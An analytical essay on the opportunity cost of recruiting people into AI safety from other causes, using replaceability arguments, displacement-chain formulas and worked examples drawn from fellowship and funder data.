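# The cost of drawing people into AI safety from other causes, universities and government

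## What AI safety field-building is and whom it recruits

AI safety field-building means bringing people into AI safety and training them for it through courses, fellowships, events and career advice. Funders also call it capacity-building. AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale, either by pursuing aims nobody intended or through human misuse. It includes technical research on how the systems behave and policy work on how companies and governments should control them.

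Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the recruitment into AI safety. Some of the people recruited would otherwise have worked in global health, biosecurity, academic machine learning or government, and whatever they would have achieved there counts against the benefits of the grant that recruited them.

Chandler Smith's career is an example of such a move. Smith worked as an engineer on global health and COVID response projects at Dimagi, a company that builds software for health workers. Smith was also a scholar at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, and by 2025 was researching systems of interacting AI agents at the Cooperative AI Foundation (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2025). Any gain for AI safety should be weighed against the effect on the health work. Another engineer with the same skills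 may have taken it over within weeks, or it may have run late for a year. Smith might also have left Dimagi anyway, for a job unrelated to AI safety. Outsiders can't tell which of these is true.

### The field, its programmes and its funders

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks from advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as language models drew attention to the subject, but 80,000 Hours credits a good part of it to deliberate recruitment.

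*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count, and estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published research for some 120 organisations and made an intuitive guess for each. One reader noticed that the new dataset had more than doubled the old estimate for 2016, and suggested that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author attributed part of the revision to a cruder model, which gives every organisation its current size from its first year. The total may also be too low because 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety jobs. They would make up about nine-tenths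 of a field of 1,100, which is hard to believe unless BlueDot defines AI safety jobs much more broadly.

BlueDot Impact is the largest of the introductory programmes. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and by 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million. A typical course takes about 30 hours, so participants can finish one without giving up a job. Fellows, by contrast, usually spend some months, often full time, on a research or policy project under a mentor, and many go straight into a job afterwards. Field-building also includes university groups, shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley, career advisers, conferences, and media projects that are often a person's first contact with the subject.

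The MATS fellowship has grown quickly. It was a side project of some Stanford students when it received its first funding, a $250,000 grant, in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. Kairos and Constellation, two other field-building organisations, expect fellowships across the field to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Those numbers count some people more than once, since about a fifth of some 600 alumni and current fellows of nine programmes had done more than one fellowship. Even so, the yearly intake is now larger than the whole field was in September 2025, at least on the count above.

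Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of field-building and by far the largest funder of AI safety. In 2025 its 11-person capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million, or about $136,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count of the field. The team covers global catastrophic risks in general, but most of its work now concerns AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and 80,000 Hours. Other funders of AI safety include Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, the Astralis Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

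Very few people decide where AI safety grants go. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend these grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers are included. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The same people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Hazell expected the total for 2026 to pass $1 billion. Good proposals were already being delayed or failing because nobody was available to assess them. Grantmakers in that position probably have little time to trace what each recruit gave up.

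### Who takes part

MATS describes four groups of scholars: industry professionals, from early-career engineers to technical leads; undergraduates with research potential; doctoral students and recent PhDs; and policy professionals, including senior policymakers, who want to move into technical work. BlueDot Impact offers its technical course to machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals. It also teaches a biosecurity course that requires no background in biology, so one of the biggest recruiters for AI safety also sends people into one of the fields that might lose people to AI safety.

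It is much harder to establish what these people did before. MATS has analysed its applicants at length, but its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) sorts them by highest degree and by whether they are still students. The degree figures for summer 2026 add up to only about 75 percent, so those for the previous cohort are more reliable: 35 percent of applicants had a bachelor's degree, 36 percent a master's and 28 percent a doctorate. Three cohorts earlier, 20 percent had a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 20 percent of the people MATS admitted in its early years had a PhD. These figures don't distinguish a doctorate in machine learning from one in epidemiology, which is the difference that matters for the cost of the move.

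MATS's empirical track in 2026 probably took far more people from computer science than from public health, because its scoring favoured applicants whose experience was close to their chosen projects. Research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical execution for 35 and soft skills for 15. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience bore directly on those projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An epidemiologist with full marks for research, whose experience the graders classed as distant, would lose 20 points out of 100. This is a sensible way to choose people for machine-learning projects.

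Some smaller fellowships publish a biography of every fellow, which allows a rough count of their backgrounds. *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, introduces 28 fellows. Nine of the ten senior fellows have served in a government, a legislature, the armed forces or an international organisation, and the tenth is a professor of public administration. Two had worked for USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, and another had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office. The junior fellows are mostly students, researchers and engineers.

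ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, draws on a different mix. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* (2026) includes a physician who had most recently practised internal medicine in Los Angeles and a software engineer who had worked for a university's global poverty research lab. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) includes someone who spent nearly ten years at the UN Development Programme, along with former staff of Google, the Federal Reserve and the UK government. Such moves worry people who think recruitment harms the fields it draws from, but they are rare. Of the 78 fellows in the three classes, fewer than ten have biographies that describe a job in a clinic, in global health or in foreign aid, and none has one that describes an earlier career in biosecurity. Far more of the fellows come from computer science, physics or law, or are still studying for a degree.

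A tally of "people from government" based on these biographies would mix those who left it with those who stayed, because fellows do not always leave their government jobs. One of the IAPS fellows is a Marine Corps pilot who still works for the Marines, on autonomous aircraft. Another was already at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Some people also use the training to enter public service. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp* quotes a graduate who had been an economist and now analyses AI risk for the British government.

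More experienced professionals are entering AI safety, or at least trying to. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 people making serious efforts to enter the field after careers in technology, law, healthcare, government and other professions. They had 15 years of experience on average. Several thought that recent upheaval in government, non-profit and technology employment had left experienced people looking for work. People who have lost their jobs give up less by moving, but at least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid positions. Seven felt that continuing to try was no longer sustainable.

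The gains and losses from recruitment are harder to measure because some people give up on joining AI safety. They may have spent months away from their old field without contributing to the new one, and no programme will list them among its successful alumni. One organisation received 670 applications for a single position. Employers also don't always want the experience people bring from other fields. A commenter on the article, who was leaving more than twenty years of public-health work, mostly in American government, had heard from multiple people that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety.

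The public record on participants' previous fields consists of a handful of biographies, some interviews and a good deal of data on degrees. MATS and BlueDot Impact do not appear to publish a breakdown of participants by the field they left, and IAPS and ERA do not summarize their cohorts.

### What a recruit gives up

The counterfactual is what would have happened without a given grant, programme or job move. For example, 123 participants in BlueDot's 2022 alignment course were later working more or less full time on AI safety, but 18 of them were already doing so when the course began. BlueDot estimated from surveys and earlier career plans that only 20 of the other 105 would not have been in the field without the course. By that estimate, the remaining 85 would have entered the field anyway, though the course may have helped them do so.

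The same subtraction applies to the losses. If 85 people would have left their previous plans regardless, the course did not take them away from work in other fields, or took away only the months by which they left sooner. A funder who credits a programme with 20 recruits should count as losses mainly what those 20 gave up. Counting the benefits for 20 people and the losses for 123 would be as much a mistake as the reverse.

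Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. For a physician who joins a fellowship, that might be the good they would have done by continuing to treat patients, or by taking a job in vaccine policy if one was available and would have done more good. Salary is a poor measure of this value because charities and governments often pay little for very valuable work.

A displaced career is the work a recruit would have done in another field had they not joined AI safety. The term fits a physician better than a second-year mathematics student, who may have had no career plan. Because so many recruits are students, much of the displaced work had not yet begun, and any estimate of it depends on a guess about what they would have done. A mathematics student might have become a malaria researcher, for example, though most do not.

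Replaceability is how closely the next available person would match someone in the same post. If a ministry can replace an official with somebody just as good, it loses little, though the replacement also leaves a job, which may set off further moves. 80,000 Hours argues that replacements in AI safety are often poor because, although some posts attract hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often significant. This is a good reason to recruit strong people, but also to ask how strong the second-best candidate was for the job they left. Advisers use the term "cause areas" for the problems they compare, such as AI safety and malaria. There is no obvious reason why talent should be scarce in only one cause area, and able people may be just as hard to replace in a malaria programme or a pandemic-preparedness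 office.

Field-builders know about this danger. 80,000 Hours says that one way field-building can backfire is by leading people into work that is less valuable than their other options. It holds that such outcomes are much rarer than good ones, because most programmes prompt people to think about their choices rather than force them down a path. That may well be right about the recruits' own judgement, but it doesn't account for what their old colleagues lost.

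How much do other fields lose when people leave them for AI safety? Would AI safety lose as much if the same people left it for those fields?

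## How to calculate the cost of one person's move

When one person moves into AI safety, several other people may change jobs as a result, and the cost of the move depends on all of these changes. Suppose Anna leaves a health charity, where she did 10 units of good a year, for a job in AI safety, where she does 40. The units are arbitrary, and for now a unit of health work counts the same as a unit of AI safety work.

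Suppose Anna leaves a charity, where her work would have produced 10 units of value, for an AI safety organisation, where it will produce 40. Subtracting the 10 from the 40 gives 30, which is a better estimate of the move's value than counting only her new job. But 30 is right only if the organisation had nobody else to hire and the charity can find nobody to replace her. If the organisation could have hired someone else, it would have got some of the 40 without Anna, and if the charity can replace her, it will keep some of the 10.

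### The replaceability argument and its decline

In its early years, 80,000 Hours presented this point as one of its key ideas. Its usual example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Somebody else would probably have taken the job and performed many of the same operations, so the surgeon's real contribution is smaller than 100 lives. *Replaceability*, by the blogger jefftk (2012), considers a similar case over a whole career. A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week from age 25 to 70 performs about 4,000 in total. If she retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved.

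A large number of applicants for a job does not show that the runner-up would be almost as good as the person hired. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, a post that the organisation now marks as out of date, argued that jobs with a reputation for doing good are so competitive that the next candidate is likely to be almost as good, and that the difference most people make by taking one is therefore "almost zero". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later rejected this reasoning in the organisation's interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020). If ability is fat-tailed, so that a few people are far more productive than the rest, the two best applicants may differ more than two applicants of middling ability.

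The early posts also did not settle how many people to count. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* applied the argument to banking and noted that whoever misses out on the job will push someone else out of another one, and so on. It treated these effects as small because banking is competitive. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the comparison with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis", criticised it for ignoring the rest of the chain, and developed a "Sophisticated Analysis" that counts every step.

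The simple comparison still reached an academic journal the following year, in MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In the paper's example, a charity doctor called Sophie saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would have saved nine, so Sophie's contribution is one. MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was arguing that a typical graduate would do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Real cases can be considerably more complex, as MacAskill conceded in a footnote. When totalling up the argument, MacAskill cautiously assumed that half the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway, which would credit Sophie with five lives a week instead of one.

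In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn objected that many employers have no fixed number of jobs. The trading firm Jane Street, for instance, hires as many qualified people as it can find, so a person who joins doesn't take anyone's place. Kuhn called this threshold hiring. One commenter replied that the threshold would slowly rise as more able people entered finance, and would eventually keep somebody else out.

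80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) made the dispute more precise. Its question was how many extra jobs come into being, on average, when one more person offers to do a certain kind of work. In the textbook model an extra worker pushes wages down very slightly. Employers then hire a little more, and some other workers leave for better pay elsewhere. The number of extra jobs is

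extra jobs = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

where e_d is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by one percent, and e_s is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks. If the two are equal, each entrant adds half a job. If workers respond three times as strongly as employers, each entrant adds a quarter. No single firm reacts to one more applicant, but if 1,000 more applicants lead to 500 more jobs, each has added half a job on average.

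The number of jobs that one extra person adds to an occupation varies widely. It is about zero where a rule fixes the number of places, as in British medical schools, and less than half in banking, because bankers can easily move to other industries. In charities it may be between a half and one, since people who badly want to do charity work tend to stay when pay falls. For very specialised posts it is close to one. These are informed guesses, because economists have rarely measured the two elasticities for a single industry. If they are roughly right, they also apply to people who leave, so someone who gives up charity work would remove between half a job and a whole job from the sector, much more than the surgeon example suggests.

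In 80,000 Hours' 2015 post *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd withdrew the stronger versions of the argument and apologised for them. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody, or may have to hire someone much worse. And if the first choice does take the job, the person who would otherwise have taken it is free to do something else useful. Todd worried that some people had turned away from high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself, because they thought somebody else would do the work. The post still defends the distinction between what people do directly and what they add, but it holds that the gap between them is so uncertain that people should either investigate the particular job or concentrate on things that are easier to judge, such as how well it suits them. Todd later called the correction relatively small.

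Todd was advising people on whether to take a job, but the same reasons count against leaving a valuable one. The old employer may find no replacement, or only a much worse one. If it finds a good replacement, that person has probably left useful work too.

### The displacement chain

A displacement chain is the series of job moves that one person sets off by taking or leaving a post. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives an example. A software developer takes a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That less skilled developer goes to Charity C, which would otherwise have hired someone barely qualified. All three charities end up with a better developer than they would have had. If the first developer later leaves for another field, the moves can run in reverse, and all three end up with a worse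 one.

To put this as a sum, let V(A, P) be the good that person A does each year in post P. If A takes the post, the total gain is

Gain = [V(A, P) − V(B, P)] + [V(B, Q) − V(C, Q)] + [V(C, R) − V(D, R)] + …

B is the runner-up for post P and takes post Q instead. C, who would have had Q, takes R, and so on. An empty post produces nothing, so the chain ends when someone takes a post that nobody else would have filled. It also ends if someone finds no useful work.

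The post that A leaves behind, H, starts another chain:

Loss = [V(A, H) − V(X, H)] + [V(X, K) − V(Y, K)] + …

Suppose X takes over an AI safety post from A and leaves post K, which Y fills. The net value of the move is the gain from having X instead of A in the AI safety post, minus the loss from having Y instead of X in post K.

In Anna's case the runner-up for the AI safety job is Beth, who would have done 32 units of good a year in it. Beth instead takes a post that would otherwise have been empty, and does 5. At the health charity Omar takes over and does 7 units where Anna did 10. He leaves behind a job in which he did 2 units a year, and nobody fills it. The full calculation is

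(40 + 5 − 32) − (10 + 2 − 7) = 13 − 5 = 8

So the move is worth 8 units a year. The charity loses only 3 units, but Omar's old employer loses 2, which a survey of Anna's former colleagues would not show. Beth's 5 units are a benefit of hiring Anna, even though the two may never have met. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* notes that taking a job can be worthwhile even for someone who would do it no better than the next candidate, because it frees that candidate for something else. In that case, the first bracket of the formula is zero and the second is positive.

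People use several shortcuts, which give different answers for Anna. Counting only her direct work gives 40. Comparing her with Beth in the new job and with Omar in the old one gives 8 − 3 = 5, which leaves out Beth's new work and Omar's old post. People can also easily treat the two jobs differently without noticing. A funder who assumes that Omar will cover for Anna but that nobody else could have done the AI safety job gets 40 − 3 = 37. A critic who compares Anna with Beth but assumes the charity lost all 10 units gets 8 − 10 = −2 and concludes that the move did harm.

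Another shortcut comes from sport. Baseball statisticians rate a player against a "replacement-level" player, roughly the one a team would call up if it were a man short. The equivalent for a job is the person who only just gets into the field. Suppose that a field has four identical posts and five people who want them, and that these people would do 40, 32, 31, 30 and 12 units of good. If the best of them leaves, the fifth gets in, and the field loses 40 − 12 = 28. Adding up the chain gives the same number, because each person in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

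(40 − 32) + (32 − 31) + (31 − 30) + (30 − 12) = 28

Comparing the best person with the runner-up would have put the loss at only 8. That comparison can also overstate what a person adds to a small field, where the gap between one candidate and the next tends to be wider. AI safety is far smaller than global health, so someone who compared Anna only with the next candidate in each field might overrate what she adds to AI safety and underrate what global health loses.

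The replacement-level method needs less information than tracing the full chain, since many people have some idea of who only just gets into their field. But the relevant field is hard to identify. Anna's charity might hire from other health charities, or from anyone in any industry who can do the same job. The method also assumes that the person who fails to get in would have done nothing useful elsewhere. The full chain is the better definition of the cost, though nobody can trace it very far.

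### When a post would have stayed empty

The result changes a great deal if either Beth or Omar is unavailable. If the AI safety organisation would have left its post empty without Anna, all 40 of her units are additional, and the move is worth 40 − 5 = 35. If Beth was available but nobody can replace Anna at the charity, Omar stays where he is, the charity loses all 10 units, and the move is worth 13 − 10 = 3. With neither Beth nor Omar, the move is worth 40 − 10 = 30, as in the simple subtraction at the start.

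| AI safety post without Anna | Health charity after Anna leaves | Gain | Loss | Net | Break-even value of AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth fills it | Omar replaces her | 13 | 5 | 8 | 5/13, or 0.38 |
| Stays empty | Omar replaces her | 40 | 5 | 35 | 1/8, or 0.13 |
| Beth fills it | Nobody replaces her | 13 | 10 | 3 | 10/13, or 0.77 |
| Stays empty | Nobody replaces her | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1/4, or 0.25 |

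Usually nobody knows in advance whether the post would have stayed empty. If the probability that it would have is p, and Omar is available, the expected net value of Anna's move is 35p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 27p. If p is 0.5, this is 21.5. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd suggested that one more entrant to an ordinary labour market adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. Using those figures for p gives a value between about 13 and 30. This is only a rough estimate, because the labour-market model treats all workers as equally skilled and so ignores the difference between Anna and Beth.

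Posts also tend to stay empty for a while before they are filled. Suppose the AI safety organisation would have taken a year to find Beth. Hiring Anna is then worth 35 in the first year and 8 in each later year, or 59 over four years. Similarly, if the charity needs six months to find Omar, it loses 7.5 in the first year instead of 5.

Todd's 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours expresses this as a "replaceability factor", which is the good a person adds divided by the good they appear to do. With both Beth and Omar available, Anna's factor is 13/40, or about 0.33, in the AI safety job and 5/10, or 0.5, in the health job. Todd admits that the name is confusing, because the factor is lower for people who are easier to replace. The interview also covers the possibility that Beth finds nothing useful to do, because AI safety has a fixed number of good posts and Anna took the last one. The gain then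 drops from 13 to 8 and the net value from 8 to 3. Todd replied that displaced people can always take an ordinary job and donate part of their pay, so Beth's contribution need not be zero, though it may well be less than 5.

### Funders with different priorities

The calculation so far counts a unit of AI safety work the same as a unit of health work, which many people dispute. A sceptic might value AI safety work at a fraction w of the figures above, and health work at its full value. If the AI safety post would otherwise have been empty and Omar is available, the move is then worth 40w − 5, which breaks even at w = 1/8. At w = 1/5 the move is worth 3, so someone who thinks AI safety work achieves only a fifth of what its supporters claim should still want Anna to go.

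The last column gives the break-even point for each case, which ranges from 0.13 to 0.77, assuming Beth's other job is also in AI safety. A sceptic who puts w at a fifth would support the move in only one of the four cases, and one who puts it at a half would support it in three. Two people who agree about the importance of AI safety can therefore disagree about Anna's move because they have different views of the two job markets.

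Beth's choice matters here too. If her other job is in health, the sceptic counts her 5 units in full and the move is worth 8w + 5 − 5, or 8w. The move then does some good as long as the sceptic gives AI safety any value at all (w above zero), because Beth's work in health makes up for the loss of Anna's.

Later links in a chain generally matter less to any particular funder. This is partly because jobs further down the chain tend to be less important, although a post at the end that would otherwise be empty can be an exception. The people further down also share fewer of the funder's priorities. Anna chose AI safety. Beth applied for the same job, so she probably cares about AI safety too, though she may also have applied for jobs in animal welfare that month. Whoever Beth displaces has no particular connection with Anna's choice. If a tenth of the people in a community put AI safety first,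 then after enough links the chance that the next person does so will fall to about a tenth, and possibly lower if the chain leaves the community.

A funder can allow for this by weighting each bracket in the formula. Suppose Beth goes into animal welfare and the funder values work there at a tenth of its face value. Her 5 units then count as 0.5, and the gain from hiring Anna falls from 13 to 8.5. This gives funders a reason to prefer recruits who will fill otherwise empty posts, since most of the value then comes from the first link, where the funder knows what the work will be.

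The same weighting makes the loss look smaller. A funder that gives health work a weight of one tenth would put the loss from Anna's departure at 0.5 units a year instead of 5. Patients lose just as much either way, though the lower figure may fairly reflect the funder's priorities. If a health funder discounted AI safety in the same way, both funders could report a gain from recruiting each other's staff. A published estimate should therefore also give the unweighted loss, so that readers can apply their own weights.

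### What a funder can observe

Much of the old job's side of the calculation can be based on known facts. The health charity knows whether it replaced Anna, how long that took and where Omar came from. Omar's previous employer knows whether it filled his post. The AI safety organisation knows who came second and can probably find out where that person went. In 2015, Todd advised applicants to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, and a funder could ask both employers the same question.

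It is harder to say whether an AI safety post would have stayed empty. The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* support both answers. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately, which suggests that there is usually another suitable candidate. Yet posts stay open for months, and some employers explicitly prefer an empty post to the risk of hiring the wrong person, so they may hire no one even when several candidates could do the job.

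Nobody can observe how much good Beth would have done in a job she never had. Interviews and work tests give the employer some idea, but one organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* points out that field-wide data on success rates and on the spread of candidates' quality are unavailable. Without them, a funder can't tell whether the runner-up is typically 5 percent or 50 percent worse than the person hired.

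The elasticities in the economic model are no easier to estimate. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how strongly the supply of nurses to a single hospital responds to pay. One estimated an elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, the other 0.1. If the supply elasticity for a whole occupation were that uncertain, and the elasticity of employers' demand were 1, an extra worker might add anything from a fifth of a job to nine-tenths of one.

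The figure of 40 for Anna's own work is also a guess. It should measure what one more person adds now, as should the 10 at the health charity. A funder can easily set it too high by looking at what people in the field achieve on average. For example, Britain already has many doctors, so one more will mostly treat less urgent cases than the average doctor does. A young organisation may be different, because an extra person can allow everyone to specialise.

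The guess about Beth affects the result much more than the guess about Omar. If Beth would have done 24 units of good instead of 32, the value of the move doubles from 8 to 16, and if she would have done 40, it falls to zero. Changing the figure for Omar by a quarter in either direction changes the result by less than 2. A funder who has time to ask only one question about Anna's move should ask the AI safety organisation how good its second choice was.

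## The view that the lost alternative is a small correction

Many people who run or fund recruitment into AI safety agree that recruits give something up, but think the loss is too small to change a decision. In the simplest version of Anna's move, her old job was worth 10 units a year and her new one 40, so counting what she gave up reduces the value of the move by a quarter, to 30. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the new job's value, since nobody knows whether the 40 should be 20 or 400.

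### A deduction of 10 to 50 percent

Todd put figures on the correction in an online exchange about 80,000 Hours' results. The organisation counted plan changes, meaning career moves it credited to its own influence, and rated them by value. A typical change rated 1 was a pledge to donate to charity made because of 80,000 Hours, and a change rated 10 was worth ten times as much. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), which the organisation now marks as out of date, counted 50 changes rated 10. Todd's announcement, *80,000 Hours annual review released* (2017), also listed ten changes rated 100, each worth more than $1 million in donations by 80,000 Hours' estimate, and one rated 1,000.

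A reader called Jan asked what 80,000 Hours was comparing these people with. Some of the most valuable career changes had taken people into the central organisations of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Those organisations hire competitively, so Jan thought the gain was only how much better the recruit was than the next-best candidate.

Todd replied that 80,000 Hours lowered its impact estimate both for what the person would have done otherwise and for the chance that somebody else in the community would soon have prompted the same move. He argued that the adjustment for what the person would have done otherwise mattered less than it might seem, because the impact of different options is fat-tailed. Someone who switches to a better option might double their impact or even multiply it by ten, so the estimate needs to fall by only 10 to 50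 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The percentages come from a simple fraction:

deduction = value of the old work / value of the new work

If the new work is worth twice the old, the deduction is half the new work's value, and if it is worth ten times the old, the deduction is a tenth.

The view becomes more persuasive when the same fraction is applied to a group. Suppose every recruit did 1 unit of good before moving, and half now do 10 while the other half still do 1. For each pair of recruits, one from each half, the new work is worth 11 and the old work was worth 2, so the deduction is 2/11, or 18 percent. The average of the two individual deductions, 10 percent and 100 percent, is 55 percent, which is too high because it gives the unsuccessful recruits as much weight as the successful ones, who produce nearly all the value.

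More generally, if a share s of recruits multiply their impact by r and the rest gain nothing, the deduction is 1/(1 − s + sr). If a tenth of recruits multiply their impact by ten, the deduction is 53 percent. If that tenth multiply it by a hundred, the deduction is 9 percent. A programme could therefore fail to raise the impact of nine recruits in ten and still have little to subtract, provided that the other tenth had gains this large.

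None of this answers Jan's point about the next-best candidate. Todd answered it by saying that the organisations were short of talent, and that a survey had found they valued extra staff highly even after allowing for replaceability. Another reader, Carl Shulman, had already pointed out that 80,000 Hours had retreated from its early claims about replaceability. Someone replied to Shulman that uncertainty about replaceability was no reason to drop it from the model, and that the central organisations usually seemed to have a choice of good candidates.

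Jan's point also affects the size of the deduction. Todd's rule gives 25 percent for Anna. But if Beth would have taken the AI safety post, hiring Anna adds 13 units. Anna's old job loses 5 units of value if Omar replaces her and 10 if nobody does, so the deduction is 38 or 77 percent. If the AI safety post would have stayed empty and Omar is available, the deduction is 13 percent. Todd's range fairly summarizes the simple case, in which nobody else is available for either job.

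### The multiplier argument

Supporters of field-building also compare a recruit's career with the time it took to recruit them. Bergal (2026), who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, makes this "multiplier effect" argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Suppose you can spend a little time either on direct work, such as safety research, or on getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life. The second option nearly doubles your lifetime impact.

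Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you. Most of the post defends the second premise with surveys by Bergal's team and accounts from people now in the field. Bergal offers intuitions about the first and admits to having no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work.

The argument should also include a premise about the work the friend would otherwise have done. If that work was worth a fraction d of the new work, your lifetime impact grows by a factor of 2 − d instead of 2. With deductions of 10 to 50 percent, the factor is between 1.9 and 1.5, so the argument still holds. Putz, inviting objections to the case for community-building, used an example with an even larger margin, in which one year of recruiting brings in one young person with a 40-year career ahead.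 Halving the value of that career to allow for the lost alternative still leaves 20 years of work for one year of recruiting. Even if the alternative was worth nine-tenths of the new work, the recruiter would still gain four years.

80,000 Hours applies similar reasoning to BlueDot Impact. If its courses made each of the nearly 1,000 former students now in AI safety about 10 percent more likely to enter the field, they would have added the equivalent of almost 100 careers. 80,000 Hours puts BlueDot's team at seven people, so each team member would account for about 14 careers, or seven after deducting half.

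A person choosing between recruiting and research can often ignore what the recruits give up, but a funder deciding whom to recruit has to count it. If a recruit's old work was worth nine-tenths as much as the new, the recruiter has still done well, but the recruit's 40 years in the new job add only the equivalent of four years of work.

The nine personal accounts that Bergal collected support the idea that the alternatives were often modest. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at Jane Street. Most of the others found the field as students. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter before turning to AI, so another field may have lost something. None of the nine describes leaving a job in health, biosecurity or government. But Bergal chose them because they do valuable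 work now, and says that they are to some extent cherry-picked, so the sample would not include people who left good jobs and failed in AI safety.

A reader asked under the post whether Bergal had factored in opportunity cost, giving public health as an example. One commenter replied that AI safety also needs operations staff, managers and communicators, and that talented people often stay out because they underrate themselves. Another said they knew two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on risks from AI. This commenter thought people shouldn't assume that a good job is good enough. They said the world faces an emergency and that many people, though not everyone, should drop their work for it.

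The two doctors' cases show that public-health experience need not hold a recruit back. They don't show how much to deduct for the work the doctors left, because the reply omits what became of it. The reply also omits how many other doctors tried the same move.

The appeal to an emergency is a better argument because it gives a reason for the new work to be worth many times the old. Qureshi (2026) summarises an interview in which Todd argued that AI research and development could be automated within a few years. Work that has to happen before then may be worth far more now than later, and Bergal says that recruits often become useful in under a year. But in Qureshi's summary, a new graduate and a senior government official have wildly different leverage, and each should weigh the urgency against their own career stage. The emergency also raises the value of the new work without necessarily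 lowering the value of the old, since a doctor in the middle of an outbreak, for example, already has urgent work.

### Five million dollars a year

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which save a life for roughly $4,000. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing a career, used deliberately sceptical assumptions and had help from Anthropic's Claude.

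The calculation starts with a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Hazem assumes that a safety career ends when AI can do the work, which leaves about 3.6 years for someone who graduates in 2029. Beginners produce less than the average researcher, so those years count as 1.7 years of average research, added to the field's total of about 15,000. Each doubling of that total reduces the risk by 5 percent of its current size. About 90 billion people are at stake, most of them not yet born.

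Adding 1.7 to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which lowers the risk by about 0.0008 percent of its size. Multiplying that by 0.75 percent and by 90 billion people gives about 5,500 lives. Hazem keeps 30 percent of this to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. That leaves about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million at $4,000 per life.

The published total for the career is $13.6 million, about twice that. In a comment, Hazem mentions a reduction of 7 percent per doubling rather than 5 percent, which would explain part of the gap. The annual figure is higher than $13.6 million divided by 3.6 because Hazem counts donations at 74 percent of face value. If AI goes well, it may soon end poverty anyway, and if it goes badly, the children the donations save will die young.

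The 30 percent is, in Hazem's words, "a judgment call". Hazem's only evidence for it is that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in research grows 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that qualified researchers are scarce, but it could equally mean that a growing number of people are waiting to take each job, which would make each researcher easier to replace.

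Hazem treats the $5.1 million as a threshold rather than subtracting the value of a displaced career from it. Anyone whose other option would do more good than that should take the other option. Hazem's own alternative was to start a company and donate the proceeds. By a rough calculation, a health worker's old job would have to save about 130 lives a year for the deduction to reach 10 percent of the $5.1 million, and about 640 for it to reach 50 percent. If the true estimate is half the published one, those numbers halve too. Few individual health workers can save that many people, so on these assumptions the lost alternative is a small correction.

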